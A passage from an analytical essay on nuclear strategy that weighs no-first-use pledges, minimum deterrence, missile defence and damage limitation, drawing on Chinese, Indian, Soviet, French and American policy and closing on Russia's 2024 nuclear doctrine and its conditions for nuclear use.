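Blair and colleagues count 445 aim points, compared with 905 for a strategy that also targets nuclear forces. If conventional weapons and cyberattacks cover 30 percent of the 445, about 310 are left. Each new American submarine would carry 16 missiles with eight warheads each, so three submarines at sea could cover the remaining aim points with 384 warheads. Two more in port bring the total to 640, a little over a third of what the United States now deploys. They would scrap the silo missiles but keep 40 bombers in reserve,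 with 450 warheads in storage, in case an enemy learns to find the submarines.

Their targets are leadership sites, banks, transport networks, oil refineries, metal works and power plants. These stay in place, whereas missiles may be launched within minutes, so giving up counterforce removes most of the military reason for speed and makes it easier to give up launch on warning too. But a government that intends to absorb an attack must still be able to give orders afterwards, so Blair and colleagues rank better command and communications above any new weapon. They wrote that parts of the American network still used 1950s technology.

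Critics object that minimum deterrence usually means threatening cities and industry. Blair and colleagues don't target people as such, but destroying a country's refineries and power plants would kill a great many. Their plan could also alarm the opponent it is meant to calm. The leadership sites it targets may include the places from which the opponent would order retaliation, and it envisages cyberattacks on command networks early in a conflict. A government losing contact with its missiles may well conclude that a first strike has begun. To prevent that fear, a state would have to leave its opponent's nuclear command alone, at least until the opponent had used a nuclear weapon.

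Russia would lose far more than the United States by giving up battlefield and forward-based weapons. The United States has about 100 bombs at bases in Europe, and Blair and colleagues consider the aircraft assigned to drop them highly vulnerable and of negligible military use. Russia would lose most or all of its roughly 1,800 shorter-range warheads, which it relies on to make up for weaker conventional forces. The case for removing such weapons is that a losing army would turn to them first, and that an advancing enemy could overrun or bomb them before they were used. Russia would want something substantial in return, probably including limits on NATO's conventional forces.

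### Why a shield can make a first strike thinkable

Missile defence can be most useful to an attacker, as Kent and DeValk's Cold War figures suggested, even though interceptors destroy only other missiles. Suppose that state A could destroy 80 percent of a rival's 200 warheads in a first strike, and that A then builds a shield able to stop 50. If A struck first, the rival would have 40 warheads left, and the shield could stop them all. If the rival struck first with all 200, 150 would still get through.

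| Warheads that land on A | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks first | 200 | 150 |
| A attacks first and the rival retaliates | 40 | 0 |

The shield stops 50 warheads if A waits and 40 if A attacks first. But a country hit by 150 warheads is hardly better off than one hit by 200, while stopping all 40 saves it from ruin. The shield is therefore much more useful to A if it attacks first. No real government could count on its strike and its shield both working this well, but its rival has to consider that they might, and can respond by building more missiles or preparing to launch them sooner.

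Schelling's well-hidden but inaccurate missile has the opposite effect, although it can only destroy cities. "Defensive" must therefore describe what a whole force enables its owner to do, not the type of weapon. Whether interceptors are defensive in this sense also depends on their location. Interceptors around A's silos rather than its cities would protect A's ability to retaliate but leave its population exposed, so they would make a first strike less attractive to the rival without making one safer for A.

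Miller notes that some older interceptors carried nuclear warheads, so a state that fired one at a missile carrying a biological weapon would be the first to use a nuclear weapon.

Gerson (2010), in *No First Use*, argues that an American pledge not to use nuclear weapons first would ease the fear that missile defences are a "safety net" to intercept any missiles that survive an American first strike. It might, but a rival that doubts the pledge will still judge the threat by the number of interceptors. A limit on interceptors well below the number of missiles a major rival could fire back after an attack would be more convincing.

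### How restraint could prevent a war

In 1982, four former American officials published the best-known case for no first use, *Nuclear Weapons and the Atlantic Alliance*. McGeorge Bundy had been national security adviser, Robert McNamara secretary of defense, George Kennan ambassador to Moscow and Gerard Smith chief negotiator in the first strategic arms talks. NATO then planned to use nuclear weapons first if it could not otherwise stop a Soviet invasion. They argued that nobody had ever given a persuasive reason to expect even the smallest nuclear use to stay limited, and that the only clear "firebreak" lay between conventional war and any use of nuclear weapons. They wanted NATO to study how it could promise not to use nuclear weapons first, while the United States remained ready to respond to a nuclear attack on West Germany.

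NATO would then need conventional forces it trusted, and they admitted that nobody knew how large these had to be. Even if military budgets had to grow faster than NATO's target of 3 percent a year, they thought the extra safety would be well worth the money. They also rejected a unilateral move to a "minimum" force of a few tens or hundreds of missiles. No first use and minimum deterrence are therefore separable, although a state that has given up first use needs fewer kinds of weapon.

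The four considered allowing a limited nuclear strike as a last resort against final defeat, but decided against it because exceptions easily become rules. Bundy later changed his mind, and in 1993 he and two co-authors accepted first use as a "defensive last resort" when it was the least bad choice. The Carnegie Endowment's *Do Unto Others* (2013) similarly proposes that the United States use nuclear weapons first only if its own survival or that of an ally were threatened, and that it not attempt to disarm Russia or China. This policy would relieve much of the fear of a first strike without a no-first-use pledge. It would do less to address the four's worry that a small nuclear attack would grow into a large one.

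Michael Gerson, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, focuses on how fear can escalate in a crisis before anyone has used a nuclear weapon. A rival that expects an American first strike may scatter its missiles, load warheads onto them, prepare to launch on warning or let field commanders decide when to fire. Each step makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. This risk adds to the danger that either side will strike because it thinks the other is about to.

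If the rival doesn't fear a first strike, it can keep its warheads in storage, wait to see whether a warning is real and leave the decision to launch with its leaders. The United States, seeing fewer forces on alert, can relax as well. Gerson adds that American behaviour would have to match the pledge. In a crisis, Washington should raise its alert level no faster than its opponent does, or the opponent will take the pledge for a bluff.

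Schelling's game illustrates how much each kind of restraint might help. In the version where a successful surprise attack is worth 0.9 to the attacker and −0.9 to the victim, a player should attack if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 10 percent. A credible pledge lowers the rival's estimate of that chance, while a change in forces raises the threshold. Suppose A gives up the weapons that could disarm B, so that B loses only 0.1 if it is attacked while waiting. If B thinks A will attack with probability p, waiting is worth (1 − p) − 0.1p to B and attacking is worth 0.9(1 − p). Waiting is now better as long as p is below 50 percent, even though B has kept all its own weapons. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why many advocates want changes in forces as well as pledges, and why one side's restraint could help even if the other does not copy it.

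There is little direct evidence that fear of American first use has these effects. Gerson cites the Gulf War of 1990–91, when Saddam Hussein dispersed his missiles and apparently authorised some commanders to use chemical weapons in certain circumstances. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and a leader facing such a powerful conventional attack would probably have dispersed his missiles anyway. *Nuclear ambiguity, no-first-use, and crisis stability in asymmetric crises* (2018) concludes that the benefits of a pledge may be overstated when one side has overwhelming conventional superiority.

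Gerson also maintains that the United States doesn't need first use. In *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Policy*, a shorter version of his argument, he considers each possible use. American conventional forces can deter a conventional attack. Evidence suggests that the threat to overthrow Saddam did more to deter a chemical attack than vague nuclear hints did. No nuclear weapon can burrow deep enough to destroy the deepest bunkers or to contain its own fallout. Conventional weapons can destroy or disable mobile missiles if the United States knows where they are. If it doesn't, it would need a prohibitive number of nuclear weapons to destroy them.

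The last point weakens his case for stability, because a no-first-use pledge does not rule out conventional attacks on nuclear forces. The pledge could even reduce stability if the United States compensated by building more conventional weapons capable of such attacks. Only the sixth component addresses that danger.

The claim that first use is unnecessary is also less convincing to some states than to others. Miller found that states which feel weaker in conventional forces reject no first use and rely on nuclear threats instead. NATO did so during the Cold War, Russia did so once it had become the weaker side, and Pakistan does so against India. Some of America's allies dispute the claim even for the United States, because they count on nuclear weapons to deter a conventional attack. The case for Russia adopting no first use would have to rest on the danger of first use, because Moscow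 does not share Gerson's confidence in conventional alternatives.

### China's pledge and its growing arsenal

For most of its nuclear history, China came closer to a strictly defensive strategy than any other major power. Since 1964 it has promised never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances. Panda and Narang describe it as the only state with an unqualified pledge, and note that for decades it made the pledge more believable by keeping warheads off most of its missiles. During the Cold War, China developed a neutron bomb but chose not to deploy tactical nuclear weapons, according to the encyclopedia article *No first use*.

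China has repeatedly tried to turn its no-first-use policy into a common rule. In 1994 it sent a draft treaty to the United States, Russia, Britain and France, the other four nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tried again in July 2024 with a two-page working paper, *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024). Beijing offered the other four a choice between a treaty and a political statement (Alberque, 2025). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs renewed the offer in 2025, presenting it as an answer to American and European doubts about whether such policies are credible. A treaty would make breaking the promise more embarrassing, but wouldn't by itself help anyone foresee a violation.

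On 6 May 2026, the president of the NPT Review Conference, Do Hung Viet, released a draft that asked all nuclear-weapon states to declare no first use and to adopt "doctrinal and force posture measures to this effect", according to Salisbury CND's *President of the NPT Review Conference responds to push for NFU* (2026). The request for changes in forces matters because words alone would satisfy only the first two components.

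China's estimated stockpile has roughly tripled since 2020, which makes its forces harder to reconcile with the old picture. In June 2026, a defence ministry spokesperson said that China keeps its forces at the "minimum level required for national security", according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026). In October, the disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a United Nations committee that the no-first-use policy had not changed and would not change. Xinhua's *中国裁军大使：反对一些国家歪曲抹黑中国核政策* (2026) reports that he also rejected three-way talks with Washington and Moscow as unfair because their arsenals are so much larger.

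The growth of China's arsenal does not by itself contradict its no-first-use pledge. A state with 200 warheads that faces accurate American missiles and a missile shield has good reason to want more. China's new silos are more troubling, because their missiles may survive only if the enemy has too few warheads to attack them all, or if China launches them before the attack lands. If China loads many silos and keeps them ready, it will be tempted to launch on warning, which would strain a defensive strategy even if China kept its pledge. For now, China seems to keep nearly all its warheads in storage, so it probably retains most of its old restraint in peacetime.

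Li argued that openness about intentions and policy is the most useful kind in present conditions. But rivals can't verify intentions, and they plan against the forces they see. Gerson noted in 2010 that Beijing had been somewhat ambiguous about how its pledge applied to Taiwan, where a war with the United States is most likely. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, Zhao (2026) thinks that widening gaps in perception shape the nuclear relationship more than deliberate design does. If he is right, it would help more for China to explain what its silos are for than to make more promises.

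### India's exceptions and Gorbachev's "reasonable sufficiency"

In its 2003 doctrine, India promised not to "be the first to initiate a nuclear strike" (quoted in The Geopolitics' *The Case for a No-First-Use Policy*). But India reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons to a major biological or chemical attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere. Panda and Narang say this was never a real no-first-use policy, and that India has since weakened it further on conventional attacks and pre-emption. Miller doubted that India would hold back if it believed Pakistan was about to launch.

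The exception for chemical and biological weapons probably does little harm to stability, because Pakistan can avoid triggering it. But if Indian leaders might pre-emptively destroy Pakistan's weapons on the strength of a warning, Pakistan has reason to disperse them early, and the pledge no longer serves its main purpose. The exception made India's policy less restrictive. Gerson reports that India apparently added it to bring the policy closer to that of the United States and other nuclear powers, and he takes this as a sign that American policy influences other states.

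The Soviet Union went further than either country in changing its forces, at least for a few years. It had pledged no first use in 1982. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, adopted a broader principle called "reasonable sufficiency", under which the Soviet Union would keep enough forces to repel an attack but not enough to mount one, and would stop trying to match every Western weapon. Singh (2023) writes in *Russia's Nuclear Strategy* that Gorbachev no longer saw nuclear parity as vital to peace, and that the danger of nuclear disaster drove him towards disarmament. In 1987 he signed the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range land-based missiles, and he also gave up the shorter-range Oka missile.

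In December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops. He would also withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained and equipped to cross rivers under fire. A purely defensive army has less need for such units, and NATO could watch them leave. Gorbachev was applying the test of effects to conventional forces, which the Chinese and Indian no-first-use pledges do not cover. The cuts and withdrawals also addressed NATO's reason for planning first use of nuclear weapons, which was the fear of a Soviet invasion.

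Reasonable sufficiency lasted only briefly after the Soviet collapse. Russian defence procurement fell by about 90 percent in the early post-Soviet years, according to Singh, and in 1993 Moscow dropped the no-first-use pledge because it no longer trusted its conventional forces to deter the United States. A related idea, that Russia should seek "minimal sufficiency" rather than parity, returned in Vladimir Putin's first years as president, but he abandoned it in 2004.

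## The case for keeping first use and damage limitation

West Germany would have been the main battlefield of the war NATO was preparing for, and four prominent West Germans soon replied to the American proposal for no first use. They were Karl Kaiser, a political scientist; Georg Leber, a former defence minister; Alois Mertes, a Christian Democratic politician; and Franz-Joseph Schulze, a retired general who had commanded NATO forces in central Europe. Their paper, "Nuclear Weapons and the Preservation of Peace", appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 1982. It objected that Bundy and colleagues wanted to prevent nuclear war, whereas NATO existed to prevent any war. A long conventional war could destroy a country as crowded as West Germany without a single nuclear explosion.

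Supporters of first use thought a no-first-use pledge would let Moscow predict the consequences of an invasion again. Soviet planners could then count divisions and expect their own territory to escape the fighting. As long as NATO might use nuclear weapons first, they could not rule out losing everything. They also had to keep their tanks spread out, since a massed army makes an easy nuclear target. Time's *The Dilemma of Nuclear Doctrine* adds that the Soviet Union's closeness to Western Europe and its conventional advantage made the threat seem necessary.

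Carrying out the threat of first use would have ruined the country it protected, because NATO's shortest-range weapons would have exploded on German soil. Kaiser and his co-authors relied on Moscow never testing the threat. They also doubted that NATO's members would pay for the conventional forces that could have replaced it. NATO now has the stronger conventional forces overall, so in Europe the argument for first use applies better to Russia than to NATO. The argument still has some merit where an attacker might win locally before help arrives, as in the Baltic states or Taiwan.

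### When nuclear war is unthinkable, smaller wars may look safe

The German worry is an instance of the stability-instability paradox. Suppose a government values a border province at 10 and expects losses of 4 from a conventional war for it, or 1,000 from a nuclear war. If it sees a 2 percent chance that the war turns nuclear, that risk adds an expected loss of 20, so it does not attack. If credible pledges cut the chance to 0.2 percent, the added loss is only 2. The government then expects a net gain of 4, so it attacks.

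In this example, the pledges made any given war ten times less likely to turn nuclear, but they raised the risk of nuclear war from zero to 0.2 percent because there would have been no war without them. If the government would have attacked even without the pledges, out of misjudgement or desperation, the pledges would have made everyone much safer. So the argument depends on how many wars the possibility of first use prevents.

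The usual example of the paradox is the Kargil war of 1999. A year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops occupied mountain positions on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India drove them out without crossing the line, and the fighting killed about a thousand people, possibly more. But India had already said it would not use nuclear weapons first, while Pakistan had made no such promise. The political scientist Paul Kapur argued that Pakistan felt free to attack because the real danger of escalation restrained India's much larger army, so on his reading the threat of first use protected the side that attacked.

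The option of first use also does not reliably prevent conventional attacks on states that keep it. Macron (2026) observed in a speech on 2 March, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République*, that salvos of missiles had recently fallen on nuclear-armed states. Israel, Pakistan and Russia have all come under missile or drone attack since 2024, and none of them has a no-first-use policy. Defenders of first use can reply that these attacks did not threaten any state's survival, and that the threat of first use was only meant to deter attacks that would.

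### Counting wars and threats

Robert Rauchhaus tested the paradox statistically in "Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis" (2009). He compared pairs of states year by year from 1885 to 2000 to see whether wars and lesser disputes were more common when neither state, one state or both had nuclear weapons. The odds of war were much lower when both had them, though they took more risks in minor disputes. Both disputes and wars were more likely when only one state had them. Rauchhaus took these results as support for the paradox.

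In "Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict" (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller pointed out that Robert Rauchhaus's results implied pairs of nuclear-armed states were 2.7 million times less likely to fight. That figure isn't credible. The standard method breaks down when one category contains no wars, because the best-fitting estimate is then that war is impossible, and the software stops at some enormous figure before reaching that estimate. Using methods better suited to the problem, Bell and Miller found no significant difference between nuclear pairs and others, either in wars or in low-level conflict. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more wars.

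That result doesn't show that nuclear weapons fail to prevent war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pair of states of this kind would normally fight once in 1,000 years, and that the records cover a combined 600 years across all such pairs. There would be a 55 percent chance of seeing no wars even if nuclear weapons had no effect. The data are too limited to distinguish strong deterrence from none. They are even less useful for judging first-use policies, because nearly all the nuclear states in them reserved the right to first use. A fair test would need many states with believable no-first-use pledges, and there haven't been enough.

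Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001 by states trying to make another state give something up. Threats from nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those from other states. These figures could hide a nuclear advantage, because nuclear powers may make harder demands and a weak state may give way before anyone threatens it. But Sechser and Fuhrmann still found no advantage after allowing for several other differences between the cases. This is evidence against relying on nuclear weapons to win concessions. It does little to weaken the argument of Kaiser and his co-authors, who wanted to keep an invader out, because Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear weapons are more useful for that purpose.

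### Calculated ambiguity

A government that wants to deter non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons must decide how precisely to say what would trigger a nuclear response. The United States practises "calculated ambiguity", keeping the option of a nuclear response open without saying exactly when it would use it. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration considered both no first use and sole purpose and concluded that either would bring an "unacceptable level of risk", because rivals could now do strategic damage to the United States or its allies by non-nuclear means. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, the administration wanted to complicate an adversary's decisions at every stage, from starting a crisis to using a nuclear weapon.

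The present administration has also kept the option of first use. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby told senators in March that the declaratory policy of Donald Trump's first term was "very good". That policy, from 2018, allowed for a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces and their warning systems.

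Defenders of vagueness argue that an exact red line would show an enemy how far it could safely go, and would force the state that drew it to fire or lose face if someone crossed it. Emmanuel Macron gave both reasons at the Île Longue submarine base. France has deliberately never defined its vital interests precisely, and Macron said a rigid guarantee to its allies would lower the nuclear threshold. The UK government is similarly vague in *The UK's nuclear deterrent*, an official guide from August 2026. It limits nuclear use to "extreme circumstances of self-defence", which include defending NATO allies, and declines to say when, how or on what scale it would act.

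In 2000, Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan described a risk of this policy that he called the commitment trap. A president hints at a nuclear response to deter a chemical attack. If the attack comes anyway, the president may feel bound to carry out the threat, even though conventional weapons would be enough, because American threats would otherwise look empty. An ambiguous threat creates less of this pressure than an explicit promise, but it still creates some. It also leaves a rival's generals to prepare for a disarming first strike, the worst case its wording allows. Richard Johnson, a Pentagon official, nonetheless called the 2022 policy "frankly, stabilizing", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden's Shift on Nuclear Policy*. He said it covered only a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks.

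Colby argues that ambiguity is worth little if nobody believes the president would act. According to Arms Control Today, he told US Strategic Command's annual conference in Omaha in August 2026 that a president offered only catastrophic options would plausibly refuse to use them. He wants more limited options. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026) reports that he fears a regional war with local nuclear use more than a mass attack on the United States. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American strategic forces, expects a greater variety of regional weapons to raise an enemy's threshold for using its own.

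Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley expect the opposite. They argue in a letter, described in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026), that weapons which leaders see as more usable will make nuclear war more likely. The senators and Correll could both be right, since Correll is talking about the enemy's threshold and the senators about the American one.

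It matters a great deal whether the new weapons are for answering nuclear use or for starting it. Colby and Correll have said little about this, but in 2022 Colby and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on Chinese troops and defence industry. Colby himself has partly described a weakness in this approach. In *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (Colby, 2026), he warns that an adversary fighting close to its own territory may be more determined than the United States. If so, it may also be more willing to answer one limited nuclear strike with another.

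France has drawn a different conclusion from the same problem and keeps the option of a single nuclear "warning", which it would not repeat, to show an attacker that the nature of the conflict had changed. It rejects battlefield use and any graduated exchange. Macron and the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française* both call this doctrine "strictly defensive". But France could fire its warning before anyone had used a nuclear weapon against it, so it uses "defensive" as Moscow does, to mean only that it would be resisting an attack on its vital interests.

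### Allies who might build their own bombs

American allies in Europe and the Indo-Pacific pressed Biden to reject both sole purpose and no first use. Their objection matters for nonproliferation because some allies may build their own nuclear weapons if they stop trusting the United States to use its weapons to defend them. Colby told the Omaha conference that the way to prevent this was to keep American deterrence credible, according to Defense Daily's *Colby*. More nuclear states would mean more arsenals to mishandle and more pairs of nuclear rivals, so a no-first-use pledge that led to even one new arsenal might do more harm than good.

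Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found in 2014 that states with security guarantees from nuclear powers were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. In a study published the same year, Fuhrmann and Sechser examined conflicts between 1950 and 2000 and found that a defence pact with a nuclear power helped protect a state from attack, but that stationing the protector's nuclear weapons on its soil brought no detectable extra benefit. Both results support alliances, but they don't separate the effect of promising first use from the effects of everything else an alliance includes, such as troops, trade and a shared enemy.

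South Korea is the most likely test case. In January 2023 its president, Yoon Suk Yeol, said publicly that the country might build its own bomb if the North Korean threat grew. That April, the United States agreed to a new nuclear consultation group with South Korea, which restated its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, 76 percent of South Koreans still favoured having their own nuclear weapons. Support was much lower among experts and officials, at about a third in a 2024 survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

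Advocates of a defensive strategy can point out that South Korean support rose this high while the United States kept the right to first use. South Korea's earlier attempt to build a bomb followed the withdrawal of a division of American troops in 1971, not a change in declared nuclear policy, and it ended under American pressure. This suggests that American troops reassure Seoul more than declared nuclear policy does. But a no-first-use pledge announced alongside a troop withdrawal would look like part of the same retreat, so its timing might matter as much as its content.

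European governments have doubts about Washington too. In February 2026 Colby told NATO defence ministers that Europe must take primary responsibility for its own conventional defence, according to Small Wars Journal's *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby* (2026). Polish prime minister Donald Tusk had already told parliament in March 2025 that Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons. So far, the governments that worry most have turned to France instead of building their own nuclear weapons. Macron named eight partners for "forward deterrence", including Germany, Poland and Britain. According to OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026), allies can join French nuclear exercises and may temporarily host French strategic aircraft.

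France recognised in 1972 that events beyond its borders could affect its vital interests, but Ifri (2026), a French research institute, describes its attempts to discuss this with European partners after the Cold War as often unfruitful. Under the new French offer, the French president alone would decide on nuclear use, and Macron ruled out a guarantee in the strict sense. Catherine Vautrin, France's armed forces minister, says in her ministry's *Time for Strategic Clarity* that the scheme complements NATO's deterrence. Britain is buying at least 12 F-35A aircraft that could carry American nuclear bombs, but the bombs would stay under American control.

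These arrangements may limit the number of nuclear states without limiting the number of warheads. CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026) describes the accompanying increase in France's arsenal as the first since 1992, and France will no longer publish the total. A supporter of no first use would say Europe does better to build the conventional forces Colby is asking for, because an ally that can stop an invasion with its own army has less need of anyone's promise to use nuclear weapons first.

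### Limiting the damage if deterrence fails

Deterrence could fail whatever anyone promises, and damage limitation is meant to reduce the number of deaths if it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first 10 warheads to land on a country would kill 20 million people, that 100 would kill 80 million and that 1,000 would kill 150 million. Destroying or intercepting 900 of the 1,000 would save 70 million lives, and stopping 500 might save 20 million. Colin Gray and Keith Payne made a similar argument in "Victory Is Possible" (1980), hoping that attacks on Soviet forces, together with missile and civil defences, could hold American deaths to about 20 million.

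Supporters also consider damage limitation more humane than threatening cities, and point out that the laws of war forbid attacks on civilians as such. If soot from burning cities is the main danger to humanity, destroying warheads before they reach cities might also reduce that danger.

Damage limitation could also support extended deterrence. A president who expects to lose 20 million people may be slightly more willing to defend an ally than one who expects to lose 150 million. Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes a stronger view held by advocates of a larger arsenal. They think the side with the advantage in an all-out war can use a small nuclear weapon without much fear of the reply, because its enemy will not dare to escalate. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found some support for this in 2013. In 20 crises between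 nuclear-armed states, the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. But the sample is small, and the United States accounts for many of the successes, so other American advantages could explain the pattern. Sechser and Fuhrmann found no such benefit in their larger set of threats.

How a country can limit damage "if deterrence fails" depends on when it acts. Once an enemy has launched everything, only interceptors and shelters can limit the damage. Attacks on silos have to come earlier, and Arms Control Today describes the traditional American requirement as stopping an enemy from retaliating against an American first strike. Such attacks are more defensible when the enemy has fired a few nuclear weapons and kept hundreds back. Striking the weapons held back would not be first use, but it would turn a limited nuclear war into a general one, and the enemy's submarines at sea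 would probably survive to retaliate.

How much damage limitation could achieve also depends heavily on the opponent. The argument for it is most convincing against North Korea, which has a few dozen warheads, because a successful attack might leave only a handful. The same success rate against Russia would leave hundreds. Nearly all the danger to civilisation comes from a war with Russia, where damage limitation offers the least protection and gives an opponent with thousands of warheads a reason to fire early.

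China is making the task harder. Kadlec (2026) told a congressional subcommittee that the United States would for the first time have to deter two nuclear peers. China has built around 350 new missile silos, and an attacker who didn't know which were loaded would have to target them all. At two warheads per silo, that would take about 700 warheads, or about 40 percent of all those the United States now deploys, before counting any for targets in Russia.

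Congress appointed a commission of 12 former officials to study this problem, and it reported in October 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture* describes the report as a consensus document with more than 80 recommendations. The commission wanted the United States and its allies to have enough conventional forces to defeat Russian and Chinese aggression at the same time, and wrote that the United States would otherwise have to rely more on nuclear weapons. Lyons (2026), in *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency*, goes further, calling for a nuclear force with enough spare capacity to remain credible in simultaneous crises. Critics reply that Russia and China would build more in response, leaving all three countries with larger arsenals and no better protected.

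The Trump administration may be moving away from damage limitation. NBC News reported in August 2026 that the administration's strategy review would put less emphasis on it, and Colby has said that neither the United States nor China can "absolutely dominate" the other. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told Breaking Defense that Washington was putting off the question of limiting damage from Russia and China at once, not giving up the capability against either. Some in Congress are resisting, and legislators have already funded the reopening of missile tubes on American submarines and ordered plans for putting more warheads on land-based missiles.

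Britain and France show that a state can keep first use without damage limitation. Each relies on a comparatively small force that could devastate Russia but not disarm it, so neither gives Moscow much reason to fear a disarming strike. If the United States did the same, it would keep the threat of first use that Kaiser and his co-authors valued and remove one of Russia's reasons to launch early. Advocates of nuclear superiority object that an American threat to use one nuclear weapon would then be a bluff, since Russia could always reply with more. France faces the same objection and answers that no attacker would want to find out whether its threat is a bluff.

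## The Russian position: a doctrine called defensive that allows first use

Russia, like France, calls its nuclear policy defensive but allows itself to use nuclear weapons first in a war. Vladimir Putin signed the current statement of the policy on 19 November 2024, replacing one from June 2020. The official English version is the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), though many writers call the document the Basic Principles.

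Russia's war plans are secret, and the Basic Principles do not summarise them. In *Nuclear Doctrine and Strategic Stability*, an essay for the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), the arms control specialist Alexei Arbatov notes that the Basic Principles are written for potential adversaries, not for the Russian president, who alone decides on nuclear use. The document is therefore good evidence of what Moscow wants its rivals to believe, but weaker evidence of what it would do.

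### Whom Russia wants to deter, and from what

In paragraph 4, Russia describes its policy as "defensive in nature" and commits to keeping its nuclear forces at a level sufficient for deterrence. If war breaks out, it aims to prevent escalation and end the fighting on terms acceptable to Russia or its allies. This could mean only that Russia will not surrender, or it could mean that Russia would use a nuclear threat or a nuclear weapon to make an enemy settle.

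Arbatov has read the phrase both ways. In *Nuclear Metamorphoses*, a 2023 RIAC article, he linked the same idea in the 2020 version to advocates of limited nuclear war, who hope that using a few nuclear weapons could end a war on good terms. After the revision, he cited paragraph 4 as evidence that Moscow had not accepted the case for gradual nuclear escalation.

According to paragraphs 9 to 11, Russia wants to deter any state or alliance that regards it as a potential adversary and has weapons of mass destruction or strong conventional forces, as well as any state that lends its territory, airspace, waters or resources to an attack on Russia. Under paragraph 10, Russia treats aggression by one member of an alliance as aggression by the whole alliance. Under paragraph 11, it treats an attack by a non-nuclear state "with the participation or support of a nuclear state" as a joint attack by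 both.

Taken literally, these rules let Moscow call the United States a joint attacker if Ukraine attacks Russia with American missiles (paragraph 11), and then call all 32 NATO members aggressors (paragraph 10). That would not by itself permit nuclear use, for which Russia sets separate conditions.

The joint-attack rule closely resembles an exception in Russia's 1995 promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Liang and Mutalov (2024) point out in *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*. That exception covered attacks made "in association or alliance with" a nuclear state. The joint-attack rule's word, "support", is looser and could include supplying weapons.

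Paragraph 15 lists ten military dangers that nuclear deterrence should neutralise. Missile defence appears twice, the second time among weapons in space. The list also includes precision conventional missiles, attack drones, the expansion of alliances, large exercises near Russia's borders and attempts to cut off part of Russian territory. Krivolapov, Trenin and colleagues, six Russian analysts, discussed the new text for the same council. Oleg Krivolapov reads the item about cutting off territory as a warning about Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania. Pyotr Topychkanov stresses that none of the dangers is in itself a reason to use nuclear weapons.

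Missile defences and precision weapons fit the narrow idea of strategic stability, but military exercises and new alliance members do not. The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) interprets the longer list as a Russian attempt to discourage NATO from strengthening its defences near Russia. Its *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2024) adds that even the earlier, shorter list was unusual among nuclear states.

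One of the principles in paragraph 16, 16(c), is "uncertainty for a potential adversary" about the scale, time and place of possible nuclear use. *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), the translation by the US Naval War College's Russia Maritime Studies Institute, uses "unpredictability", which sounds more menacing, but the Russian word, *neopredelyonnost*, is closer to "uncertainty". In either translation, Russia deliberately keeps its rivals guessing, as the United States does with calculated ambiguity.

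The 2020 doctrine already included the principle of uncertainty. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy noticed that Moscow removed another principle in 2024, compliance with international arms control obligations. Russia had suspended its participation in New START in February 2023.

### Five conditions for nuclear use

In paragraph 18, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if someone attacks it or its allies with weapons of mass destruction. It reserves the same right against conventional aggression that creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty and/or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. Paragraph 19 gives five more specific conditions, any of which could lead to first use.

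| Condition | In the 2020 text? | Would a nuclear response be first use? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Reliable data on a launch of ballistic missiles at Russia or its allies | Yes | Yes, if the missiles are conventional or the warning is false |
| (b) Use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies or Russian forces abroad | Yes, except for forces abroad | Yes, if the attack was chemical or biological |
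| (c) Actions against critical sites that would disrupt a nuclear response | Yes | Yes, unless the attack was nuclear |
| (d) Conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty and/or territory of Russia or Belarus | Yes, but with a higher bar and without Belarus | Yes |
| (e) Reliable data on a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the border | No | Yes, unless they have already used nuclear weapons |

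Condition (a) does not mention nuclear warheads, so a salvo of conventional ballistic missiles would technically meet it. PISM thinks this reading stretches the text. For years, Russian thinking on the subject has concerned a major attack on Russia's nuclear arsenal and leadership, not the limited number of shorter-range missiles Ukraine has received.

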